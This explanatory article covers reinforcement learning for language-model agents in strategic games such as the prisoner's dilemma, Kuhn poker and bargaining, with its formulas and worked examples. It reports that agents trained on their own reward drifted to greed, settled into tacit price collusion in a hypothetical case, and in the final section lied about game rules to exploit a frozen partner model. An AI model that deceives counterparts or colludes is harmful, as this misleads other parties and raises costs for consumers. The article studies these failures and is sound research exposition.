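# Reinforcement learning for language-model agents in strategic games, and what goes wrong when other agents' incentives are ignored

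## What do game, equilibrium and reinforcement learning mean when the player is a language model?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the results and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Language models are programs that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and developers use reinforcement learning to turn them into agents that negotiate, bid, trade and play games. An agent's score in these settings depends on what other agents do, and they may be learning too. But the usual training signal is only the agent's own score, called its task reward. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on several parties, provides terms for describing what this signal leaves out.

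*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) begins with a hypothetical case. Two organisations each use a language-model agent for purchasing, and the agents meet repeatedly on the same digital marketplace. Neither organisation told its agent to collude, but without any agreement the agents settle into a way of splitting prices that suits both organisations and raises costs for downstream consumers. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the game an externality.

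Each agent learned to earn more, so the training worked by the measure the developers chose, but that measure is flawed. It is still unclear what a better measure would contain, whether agents trained on it would behave differently, and how anyone could check.

### Games and equilibria

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's actions. A player's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, writes a policy as a function $\gamma$ from a player's information to a probability for each action. A best response is a policy that earns the highest possible payoff given the other players' policies.

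If every player's policy is a best response to the others, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. For two players A and D with expected payoffs $u_A$ and $u_D$, the conditions are

$$u_A(\gamma_A^*, \gamma_D^*) \ge u_A(\gamma_A, \gamma_D^*) \quad \text{and} \quad u_D(\gamma_A^*, \gamma_D^*) \ge u_D(\gamma_A^*, \gamma_D)$$

for every alternative $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_D$. Nash (1951) proved that every finite game has at least one such point, as long as players may randomise. The conditions rule out only the gains a player could make by changing alone. Two players who would both be better off if they changed together can be stuck at a Nash equilibrium, and a cartel is at one if each member would lose by breaking ranks.

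A correlated equilibrium drops the assumption that players randomise independently. A device draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by disobeying while the others obey. A traffic light is a standard example, because a driver who sees red expects cross traffic and prefers to stop, while a driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to stop and prefers to go. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are drawn independently. Agents that meet repeatedly may not need a device, since they can use their shared history to coordinate. For example, two bidders can take turns winning without exchanging a message.

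In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. An equilibrium policy also guarantees its player a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, which is why Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, call equilibrium strategies "safe". In a general-sum game, such as the one the purchasing agents play, both sides can gain or lose together. These games can have several equilibria with very different payoffs, and an equilibrium policy does not offer the same guarantee of a minimum payoff.

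Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, define it for two-player zero-sum games that fit in a table. Let $A_{ij}$ be what the row player wins, and the column player loses, when they choose row $i$ and column $j$. The row player picks rows with probabilities $p$, the column player picks columns with probabilities $q$, and

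$$\text{Exploit}(A,p,q) = \underbrace{\max_i (Aq)_i - p^\top A q}_{\text{what the row player could gain}} + \underbrace{p^\top A q - \min_j (p^\top A)_j}_{\text{what the column player could gain}}$$

The sum is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The row player always plays rock, and the column player picks each action a third of the time, so both average 0. The row player can't gain by switching, because every action averages 0 against an even mix. The column player could switch to paper and win every round, a gain of 1. Exploitability is the sum of the two gains, which is 1. If both players always played rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, and exploitability would be 2.

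A player who always plays rock earns an average of 0 against the even mix, the same as a perfect player, so you can't see the weakness in its payoff. It shows up only in the second part of the formula, which measures what the opponent could have earned by playing paper every time.

Nie and colleagues divide the sum by twice the range of payoffs in the table, here 4, which turns the 1 into 0.25. Since the sum can never exceed the range, the result can never exceed 0.5. A value of 0.25 is therefore half the worst possible value, though it could be mistaken for a quarter of it.

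### The prisoner's dilemma and Kuhn poker

Two small games recur in research on strategic language models. The first is general-sum. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and Arumugam and colleagues use the standard payoffs (own payoff first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

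A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, even though both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. A game like this is called a social dilemma: each player gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does so than if everyone cooperates.

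In the iterated version, the players meet for many rounds and can respond to each other's past moves. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. Always-defect defects in every round. Over the eight rounds that Arumugam and colleagues use, two tit-for-tat players earn 24 points each and two always-defect players earn 8 each. When tit-for-tat meets always-defect, it loses the first round and defects from then on, so it earns 7 points and always-defect earns 12. Always-defect wins that match but earns only half as much as a tit-for-tat player does against another tit-for-tat player.

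Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium when the players know which round is last. The best response to it over eight rounds is to cooperate seven times and defect at the end, for 26 points. If both players expect this, neither has a reason to cooperate in round seven either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In an open-ended game, the answer depends on how much players value future points. If a point one round later is worth $\delta$ points now, cooperating forever against grim trigger is worth $3/(1-\delta)$. Defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in each later round, or $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good if $\delta$ is at least 1/2. Tit-for-tat forgives, so a player can also alternate between defecting and cooperating against it, and $\delta$ must be at least 2/3 to make that unprofitable. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any $\delta$, so the repeated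 game can have both good and bad equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the players will reach.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, train on ten-round games with $\delta = 0.9$. They found no difference between training on fixed-length and random-length games, so backward reasoning from the last round seems to matter less for learning agents than it does in theory.

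Kuhn poker is a zero-sum game with hidden information. Kuhn introduced it in 1950 in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* as a version of poker small enough to solve completely. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip into the pot and draws one card, which they keep hidden. The first player can then bet one more chip or pass. If the first player bets, the second can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins. If the first player passes, the second can also pass, in which case the higher card wins, or bet one chip, in which case the first player must call or fold.

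The first player has a whole family of equilibrium policies, one for each value of a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/3. The second player has only one. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), on poker agents that learn to exploit weak play, lists the probabilities of betting or calling:

| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, opening | $\alpha$ | 0 | $3\alpha$ |
| First player, facing a bet after passing | 0 | $1/3 + \alpha$ | 1 |
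| Second player, after a pass | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player, facing a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

A bet with the jack is a bluff, since the jack can never win a showdown. The first player makes one bluff for every three bets with the king, which makes calling and folding equally good for a second player who holds the queen. When that player faces a bet, the first player has the jack one time in four. Calling wins 2 chips in that case and loses 2 in the other three, for an average loss of 1 chip, and folding also loses 1. Calling would be better if the first player bluffed more often, and folding would be better with fewer bluffs.

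Against the second player's equilibrium policy, the first player averages −1 chip with the jack, −1/3 with the queen and +7/6 with the king. The three cards are equally likely, so even with perfect play the game is worth −1/18 of a chip per hand to the first player. Kuhn attributed this loss to having to move first. Interpreting an agent's poker winnings therefore requires knowing which seat it played, or averaging over both seats, where the fair value is zero.

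Suppose the second player makes one mistake, always folding the queen to a bet. A first player at the $\alpha = 0$ equilibrium never opens with a bet, so it doesn't benefit from the mistake and still loses 1/18 per hand. The best response is to bet with every jack. The jack then averages −1/2 instead of −1, and the first player wins 1/9 per hand. But this makes the first player exploitable, because it now bets only with jacks, and an opponent who notices can call every time and take two chips. Learning whom to exploit also takes time. Hoehn and colleagues' program estimated a fixed opponent's habits from its play, and even in this tiny game it needed about 200 hands to come close to the highest possible winnings.

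### How a language model makes a move

A language model plays a game through a program that describes the state of the game in text (the rules, what has happened so far, the model's own card). The model writes a reply, which usually begins with some reasoning, and the program searches the reply for an action. Arumugam and colleagues look for a fixed word such as BET or FOLD on the last line. Strictly, the model's policy is a probability distribution over whole replies, so the probability of betting is the total probability of all replies that the program reads as a bet.

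In Zhu's framework, the model is fixed and a player chooses only the prompt, so some action probabilities may be impossible to achieve. Training changes the model itself and can shift the probabilities much further than prompting can.

The wording of the prompt matters because models have read about famous games. Piche and colleagues never mention the prisoner's dilemma in their prompts and call the two actions A and B. Nie and colleagues measured how much recognizing a game can hide a model's weakness at solving it. Their untrained model did well on textbook games under their usual names. Given anonymous tables of numbers, it came near an equilibrium in 34% of games with two actions per player and 2% of games with five, even when only the best of four answers was counted.

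Randomising is also difficult for a language model. In the equilibrium that Arumugam and colleagues use as their standard, $\alpha = 1/3$, the first player should bet a third of the time when it holds a jack. A model can do this only if repeated samples from the same prompt end in different actions in the right proportion. After fine-tuning on examples, Arumugam and colleagues' models often produced the same sequence of actions every time. Nie and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model write out both players' probabilities in a fixed data format.

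Sometimes the program finds no action in the model's answer. This happened to Arumugam and colleagues in 3–9% of rounds, depending on the game and the model. Their program then prompts the model for a final action and takes the valid word to which the model gives the highest probability. This last step isn't random, which is harmless in the prisoner's dilemma but slightly distorts a game that calls for bluffing at a set rate. Formatting errors can also look like bad strategy. When Nie and colleagues tried a larger untrained model, Qwen3-32B, only 8% of its answers were in the required format, so they rightly did not treat its near-zero score as a measure of its reasoning.

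### How training changes the policy

Training often starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect examples of good play and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the model more likely to produce each next token in the examples. Arumugam and colleagues took their examples from simple rule-based players such as tit-for-tat, and Nie and colleagues took theirs from a solver that computes exact equilibria. At this stage the model learns to imitate the examples but receives no feedback on what a move earned.

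Reinforcement learning supplies that. The model plays, and each attempt earns a reward. In a game of several rounds this is the return, the sum of the payoffs, often with later ones discounted. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$ so that the expected return $J$ rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

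Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the gradient of its logarithm points towards weights that make the action more likely. The advantage $A_t$ is how much better the action did than some baseline, and it sets the sign and size of the update. If we used the raw return instead and all returns were positive, every update would make the sampled action more likely, and only the size of the update would distinguish better actions from worse ones. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action removes much of the noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

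Older methods train a second network to predict the baseline. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, replaced it with something much simpler in Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes $G$ attempts from the same starting point, and the average reward of the group is the baseline:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

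Suppose four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the first and fourth texts more probable and the second and third less probable. *FIPO* (2026), a paper on finer-grained credit, points out that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed. If a blunder loses a game that opened well, the update makes both the sound opening and the blunder less probable.

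The exact figures depend on how a program computes the standard deviation. Some programs divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.58 and shrinks the advantages to ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on alternative update rules, lists this choice as one of the things that affect the estimate.

Several properties of the formula become important once the reward includes penalties. If only the first attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group. Adding the same amount to all four rewards, or multiplying them all by ten, leaves the advantages unchanged. With two attempts, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, however small the difference between their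 rewards.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. In the objective that *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open-source training system, sets out, each token of an attempt with advantage $\hat{A}$ contributes

$$\min\big(\rho\hat{A},\ \bar{\rho}\hat{A}\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\rho$ is the new probability of the token divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the same ratio cut off at $1-\varepsilon$ below and $1+\varepsilon$ above. GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each attempt, then over the attempts in the group, and changes the weights to raise the result. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the value Arumugam and colleagues use, a token in the first attempt stops gaining from the update once its probability has risen by a fifth. A token in the second attempt gets no further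 push down once its probability has fallen by a fifth.

The last term is the penalty for drift. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It is zero when the two agree. For example, if betting with a jack is treated as a single choice, and the reference model bets a third of the time and the trained model two thirds, the divergence is about 0.23. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. Arumugam and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.2 for Kuhn poker because a weaker penalty let the model's betting become degenerate. Piche and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero for the prisoner's dilemma and to 0.001 for their bargaining games. A strong penalty preserves the model's language and habits, including the bad ones.

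In games, two attempts can earn different rewards because of the deal rather than the play. Piche and colleagues therefore group games that share a random seed, and so the same chance events. From each attempt's reward they subtract the average reward of the others in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 give advantages of +2/3, −2/3, −2/3 and +2/3, which have the same signs as before.

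The opponent's policy enters these formulas only through the rewards, as the deal of the cards does. If the first and fourth attempts earned their reward of 1 by bluffing an opponent who always folds, the update makes bluffing more likely, and no term accounts for how the same policy would have done against an opponent who calls.

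## What does training on an agent's own reward leave out?

Writing out the return in full shows where the opponent comes in. Piche and colleagues define each player's expected return as a function of every player's policy. For player 1 of two, with discount factor $\delta$, it is

$$J^1(\pi^1, \pi^2) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi^1, \pi^2)}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \delta^t\, r^1(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\Big]$$

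Here $\tau$ is a complete game, $s_t$ is the state in round $t$, and $a^1_t$ and $a^2_t$ are the two players' actions. The opponent's policy $\pi^2$ helps determine which states occur, and the opponent's actions directly affect the payoff $r^1$. Training on task reward adjusts $\pi^1$ to raise $J^1$ and takes $\pi^2$ as given.

Developers often train against a pool of opponents instead of a single one. If opponent $o$ appears in a share $w_o$ of the games, the objective becomes

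$$J_{\text{pool}}(\pi) = \sum_o w_o\, J^1(\pi, o)$$

### A best response to the pool

Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that if the opponents' strategies never change, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the learner's action. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) uses the same equivalence to show that a best response exists. Tit-for-tat counts as a fixed opponent because its rule stays the same, but the state has to include the earlier moves it reacts to.

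If training succeeds, it finds a best response to the pool of training opponents, weighted in the proportions the developers chose. An opponent outside the pool has zero weight, so the policy's results against it don't affect the objective.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the proportions matter. With $\delta = 0.9$, the formulas in the previous section give 14 for always defecting against tit-for-tat and 30 for always cooperating. Against a player who cooperates unconditionally, always defecting earns $5/0.1 = 50$ and always cooperating still earns 30. If tit-for-tat makes up a share $p$ of the pool, always defecting averages

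$$14p + 50(1-p) = 50 - 36p$$

This is more than 30 whenever $p$ is below 5/9, so between these two policies, task reward favours defection unless tit-for-tat makes up more than 5/9 of the pool. A developer who fills the pool with partners that always cooperate, perhaps hoping to teach cooperation, therefore rewards defection instead.

A policy that responds to its partner's moves can do better than either. For example, a policy could defect in round one to test its partner, then cooperate in round two. If the partner cooperates in round two, it must be the unconditional cooperator, and the policy defects from then on. If the partner defects, the policy treats it as tit-for-tat and cooperates from then on.

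| Policy | Against tit-for-tat | Against unconditional cooperator | Against grim trigger (not in the pool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 50 | 14 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Test, then decide | 29.3 | 48.2 | 5 |

At $p = 5/9$, where the two unconditional policies tie at 30, the testing policy averages 37.7, and no policy does better against this pool. But it does very badly against grim trigger, which plays exactly like tit-for-tat for the first two rounds and then keeps defecting while the testing policy goes on cooperating. More training on the same pool wouldn't fix this. Tit-for-tat always returns to cooperation, so the policy never meets a partner who keeps defecting, and its reward doesn't depend on how it would respond to one.

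### Opponents that also learn

When the other agents are training too, $\pi^2$ changes from one update to the next. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write out what happens when two agents each follow their own reward. With weights $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ and a step size $\eta$, they update at the same time:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} J^1(\theta^1, \theta^2), \qquad \theta^2 \leftarrow \theta^2 + \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} J^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

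Each gradient is correct for the opponent that produced the last batch of games, but that opponent has changed by the next batch. The gradient also has no term for the effect of player 1's behaviour on what player 2 learns. Researchers call agents that update this way naive learners and still usually use them as the baseline. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), for example, two language models play an episode and then both update, each treating the other as a stationary part of its environment.

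An opponent can react to an agent's moves within a game, and it can also learn from them between games. If the agent defects and an opponent playing tit-for-tat retaliates in the next round, the retaliation lowers the agent's return, and training can take the loss into account as long as it credits each move with the payoffs that follow. If the opponent instead changes its weights after the game, the loss comes in later games, so the return for this game doesn't include it.

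External regret, a standard measure in online learning, ignores how an opponent would have responded to different moves. It compares a player's earnings with what the best single action would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. Suppose two tit-for-tat players cooperate for 100 rounds and earn 300 points each, without discounting. Defecting every time against the same recorded moves would have earned 500, so each player has a regret of 200. But the opponent would have retaliated, so defecting would have earned only 5 + 99 = 104. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, point out that if both players keep their external regret low, their average play converges to mutual defection. Their alternative measure includes the opponent's responses to the hypothetical moves, and two tit-for-tat players do well by that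 measure.

Researchers ran into the problem long before language models. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each situation. All of them learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat player. They had more trouble against another learner, partly because it was also adapting, which made the environment non-stationary.

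Foerster and colleagues later trained pairs of naive learners in a version of the game that pays each player −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, players averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost pure defection, even though the discount factor of 0.96 was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. A likely reason is that a randomly initialised partner doesn't systematically reward cooperation. With the payoffs used above, against a partner who cooperates half the time regardless of what the other player does, defecting earns an average of 3 per round and cooperating earns 1.5. Both learners therefore drift towards defection before either has learned to reciprocate.

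This result doesn't hold in every game. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two neural networks to collect apples in a grid world, each treating the other as part of the environment. A player could temporarily remove its rival from the game by hitting it with a beam, which earned no direct reward but left more apples for the attacker. The agents learned to attack often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful. In a second game, two wolves hunted prey and earned more if both were nearby when it was caught. Raising that bonus led to more joint hunting. Arumugam and colleagues overstate these findings when they cite them as showing that independent learners converge to defection.

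Larger networks attacked more in the apple game, where aiming the beam is the harder skill, but hunted together more in the wolf game, where coordinating is harder. So we can't assume that more capable learners will be more selfish, or less. Unlike these networks, language models start with habits learned from human text, but training on their own reward has pushed them towards defection too.

### Best responses that others can exploit

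A best response tends to be extreme, even when the weakness it exploits is slight. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Always playing paper wins an average of 0.1 per round, more than any other strategy. A learner that fully maximizes its reward therefore ends up playing paper every time, and an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win 1 per round, ten times what the learner was gaining.

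Exploiting a weak opponent carried the same risk in Kuhn poker. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes experiments from 2007 in which researchers computed counter-strategies to particular poker players. These counter-strategies performed poorly against other players. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) draws on the same experiments and adds that an opponent could play badly on purpose at first, then punish whoever adapts to it. The damage is small if the real opponent is close to the one expected. In the example above, playing paper still breaks even against an opponent who plays rock and scissors equally often. The larger risk comes from opponents who are very different from any in training, or who are looking for the weakness.

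Training two learners against each other doesn't reliably remove this weakness. Foerster and colleagues tested naive learners on matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. The learners instead learned nearly deterministic rules that were easy to exploit. The probability of equilibrium play at the end of training was 0% with exact gradients and 13% with gradients estimated from samples. As with the player who always played rock, the weakness didn't show in their average reward, which was 0.

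### Games with several equilibria

Arumugam and colleagues write that the payoff term alone carries "no equilibrium incentive". That is true of training against a fixed pool of opponents. But if all the agents are learning and each reaches a best response to the others, they are at a Nash equilibrium by definition. Task reward doesn't guarantee that they will reach one, and in many games it matters just as much which one they reach.

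The stag hunt is the standard example. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Leibo and colleagues give these payoffs (own payoff first):

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A hunter whose partner goes for the stag does best by joining in, so neither has a reason to cheat as they would in the prisoner's dilemma. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, which pays a quarter as much. If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, hunting stag earns $4q$ on average and hunting hare earns $3q + (1-q) = 1 + 2q$, so stag is better only if $q$ is above 1/2. A learner whose partner hunts stag 40% of the time averages 1.6 for stag and 1.8 for hare, so it shifts towards hare. If the partner is learning too, it then has even less reason to hunt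 stag. If both had started at 60%, the same training would have led them both to hunt stag.

Exploitability is zero at both equilibria, so it can't tell the good outcome from the bad one.

If the payoff when both players hunt hare rises from 1 to 2, hunting stag together still gives each of them twice as much, but hunting stag is worthwhile only if $q$ is above 2/3. Game theorists now call hare the risk-dominant choice, because it is better against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either. (With the original payoffs, the two choices do equally well against such a partner.) Garrido-Merchán lists among the known failures of independent learning that learners whose choices are noisy tend to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium even if another one gives everybody more.

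In their paper on *MAPoRL*, a method for training language models to collaborate, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to agents that work on a problem together. In their toy model, two agents choose in each turn whether to collaborate or act independently. Collaborating gives a lower reward at first, $R_{\text{col}} < R_{\text{ind}}$, because a partial idea is less likely to be correct than a conventional answer. Once the agents have collaborated often enough, both receive a reward of 1 in every later turn, whatever they do. In the paper's description, each agent's collaborative actions count towards this threshold, but in its calculations, only the turns in which both agents collaborate count.

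In the simplest version there are two turns, and collaborating together once is enough. A learner whose partner collaborates with a fixed probability $\pi$ should collaborate in the first turn if

$$(1 - R_{\text{ind}})\,\pi \ge R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}$$

For example, suppose the reward is 0.6 for acting independently and 0.3 for collaborating. If both agents collaborate in the first turn, each gets 1.3 in total. If neither does, each gets 1.2. If only one does, that agent gets 0.9. The condition then requires $\pi$ to be at least 3/4, so a learner whose partner collaborates 70% of the time still gets more reward on average by working alone.

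Park and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner in games of 10 and 20 turns, averaging over 5,000 random draws of the rewards. A learner facing a partner who collaborated 50%, 60% or 70% of the time tended to avoid collaboration. Two joint learners collaborated much more, starting from the first turn. Park and colleagues computed an equilibrium for the joint learners by working backwards from the last turn, rather than training agents by trial and error. Each player's payoff in this calculation included a small bonus for randomising.

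The two-turn version suggests where the advantage comes from. As the bonus for randomising shrinks to zero, the joint learners settle on collaboration if collaboration is risk-dominant, which by the paper's proof requires $1 > 3R_{\text{ind}} - 2R_{\text{col}}$. (The paper's statement of the result swaps the two symbols.) This is equivalent to the condition for a learner whose fixed partner collaborates half the time. Joint learning therefore has no advantage over learning with such a partner in the two-turn game. In the example above, with rewards of 0.6 and 0.3, the joint learners would also work alone.

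Longer games are different because a partner who randomises can't be relied on. If the agents need to collaborate on each of the first nine turns, a partner who collaborates 70% of the time will do so in about 4% of games. A partner who also wants to reach the threshold can do so in every game. The toy model supports the claim that an unresponsive partner can make collaboration a losing choice, but it gives weaker support for joint training as a remedy. The paper's experiments with real language models don't settle the question. They compare jointly trained models with untrained and supervised ones, but include no model trained against a fixed partner.

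### Costs to people outside the game

The returns $J^1$ and $J^2$ contain only the players' payoffs. Suppose the two purchasing agents from the introduction discover an arrangement that earns each organisation 1 more per deal. Their training signal is the same whether the arrangement costs consumers 0.1 or 10.

Piche and colleagues mention that in 2025, crawlers collecting training data for language models sent so much traffic to small code-hosting sites that some went down. The crawlers' operators got data while the sites' users dealt with the outages. Reinforcement learning may not have played any part in this, but a reward based on the amount of data an agent downloads would also leave out the harm to those users.

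Adding up the players' rewards still leaves out the effects on everyone else. Piche and colleagues use the sum to train a cooperative baseline, and it does remove the conflict between the players. But if the players are competing sellers, cooperation between them means higher prices for buyers. A method that helps agents escape a prisoner's dilemma could also help them form a cartel, provided the cartel can hold together. Judging whether cooperation is good requires knowing who it harms, and that information has to come from outside the players' payoffs.

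### When task reward is enough

If there is only one player, task reward leaves out nothing strategic. A model that solves a maths problem alone faces no other player who could learn, exploit it or fail to coordinate with it. It can still harm people outside the task, and the reward leaves out that harm.

Training on an agent's own reward is also enough when the opponents are fixed and the training pool matches the opponents the agent will meet. Sandholm and Crites's learners did as well as possible against tit-for-tat by following their own reward. An agent that will only play one unchanging program should exploit that program as fully as it can. Its weaknesses don't matter if no other opponent can exploit them, and a safer policy would earn less reward.

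Giving all the agents the same payoff removes any conflict between them, but it doesn't ensure that they coordinate. Suppose there are two doors, and two agents earn a point if they both go through the same one. A single planner who controls both agents can pick either door, but agents who learn separately may settle on different doors. Garrido-Merchán warns that treating the game as one joint decision hides this problem.

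Whether an opponent is fixed also depends on how long the agent will be in use. A language model with frozen weights can react to the conversation, but it is still a fixed opponent until its developer replaces it with a new version.

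## How did language models behave after training on their own reward?

Language models often cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma before any training on it. Piche and colleagues tested whether a model still cooperates after training on its own reward. They used two bargaining games and the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with its actions labelled A and B.

### Two bargaining games

In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round. An item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and the players can see each other's values. They simultaneously request a number of each kind. If their requests for a kind add up to ten or less, they get what they asked for. Otherwise they share the ten in proportion to their requests.

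Suppose books are worth 10 each to Alice, hats are worth 10 each to Bob, and everything else is worth 1. If Alice takes the books and Bob takes the hats, and they split the balls equally, each earns 105. If both ask for everything, each gets half of everything and earns 60. But asking for more never earns a player less in that round, so the only reason for either to hold back is the prospect of later rounds.

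Trust-and-Split adds hidden information and conversation. The players divide ten coins, and each privately receives a different hand: rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. A player holding rock doesn't know whether it faces paper or scissors, so the players need to talk. Each sends one message, then both request coins. The program reveals the hands and requests before the next round, so a player can catch a lie.

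The rules imply the following average payoffs per round, if each player holds the winning hand half the time:

| Behaviour | Player | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Both leave the coins to the winning hand | 50 | 50 |
| Both always ask for all ten coins | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Player always asks for ten, partner cooperates | 52.5 | 25 |
| Player also lies about its hand, and partner believes it | 55 | 0 |

Against a cooperative partner, a player gains very little by being greedy and only slightly more by lying, but greed halves the partner's income and lying leaves the partner with nothing.

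### Cooperation declined in self-play

Piche and colleagues used self-play to train Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, which have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model played both seats with the same weights. They reinforced each seat's moves according to that seat's own payoff, using the version of GRPO that compares games with the same random seed. They trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights about 0.1% the size of the model.

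All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started with a higher average reward than mutual defection gives, then drifted down towards it. In the bargaining games, the Qwen models briefly got higher rewards than greedy play gives before falling back to it. The Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and moved directly to greedy play, so they had little cooperation to lose in those games.

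Reinforcement learning can lower the reward it is meant to raise because each update follows the player's own incentive to defect and treats the partner as fixed, as with Foerster and colleagues' naive learners. In self-play the partner has the same weights, so it shifts towards defection too. When both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate 80% of the time, regardless of earlier moves, they average 2.76 each. They average 2.25 when they cooperate 50% of the time and 1 when they never cooperate.

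The models could learn to cooperate. Piche and colleagues rewarded each player with the sum of both payoffs, and the resulting agents earned the maximum possible in Trust-and-Split when they played each other. Agents trained on their own reward easily exploited these cooperative agents. Adding earlier versions of the model as opponents made no noticeable difference to either kind of training, so a lack of variety in self-play doesn't explain the greedy play.

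In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all ten coins. This is weak evidence of honesty, because an agent gains nothing by lying if its partner will ask for all the coins whatever it hears.

### A trained model learned to deceive a frozen one

A model earns more reward by lying when its partner acts on what it says. Piche and colleagues trained a model on its own reward in Trust-and-Split against a frozen partner, which in their main test was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. In three runs, the learner began to exploit this partner after about 50 training steps.

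Qwen2.5-7B was also trained against GPT-5 nano, a closed model from OpenAI. It did badly at first, but after about 150 steps it was earning more at GPT-5 nano's expense, and the gap kept widening. There was only one run because access to GPT-5 nano cost about $300.

In sample conversations, the learner sometimes misstated which hand beats which to claim the high-value role, and its partner accepted the claim and gave up the coins. In the example with GPT-OSS-120B, the larger model reasoned about arithmetic and did not consider whether the other player might be lying.

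The training did not reward lying as such. The learner found that a false claim changed what its partner asked for, and a best response to a gullible opponent would exploit that. The experiment provides less evidence about how vulnerable strong models are, because GPT-5 nano is the smallest model in its family and Piche and colleagues ran both frozen models at low reasoning effort. The paper calls them "advanced", which makes the result sound more general than it is. A partner that reasons for longer, or has a warning about false claims, might be much harder to fool.

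### Rewarding only wins can fail to teach the game

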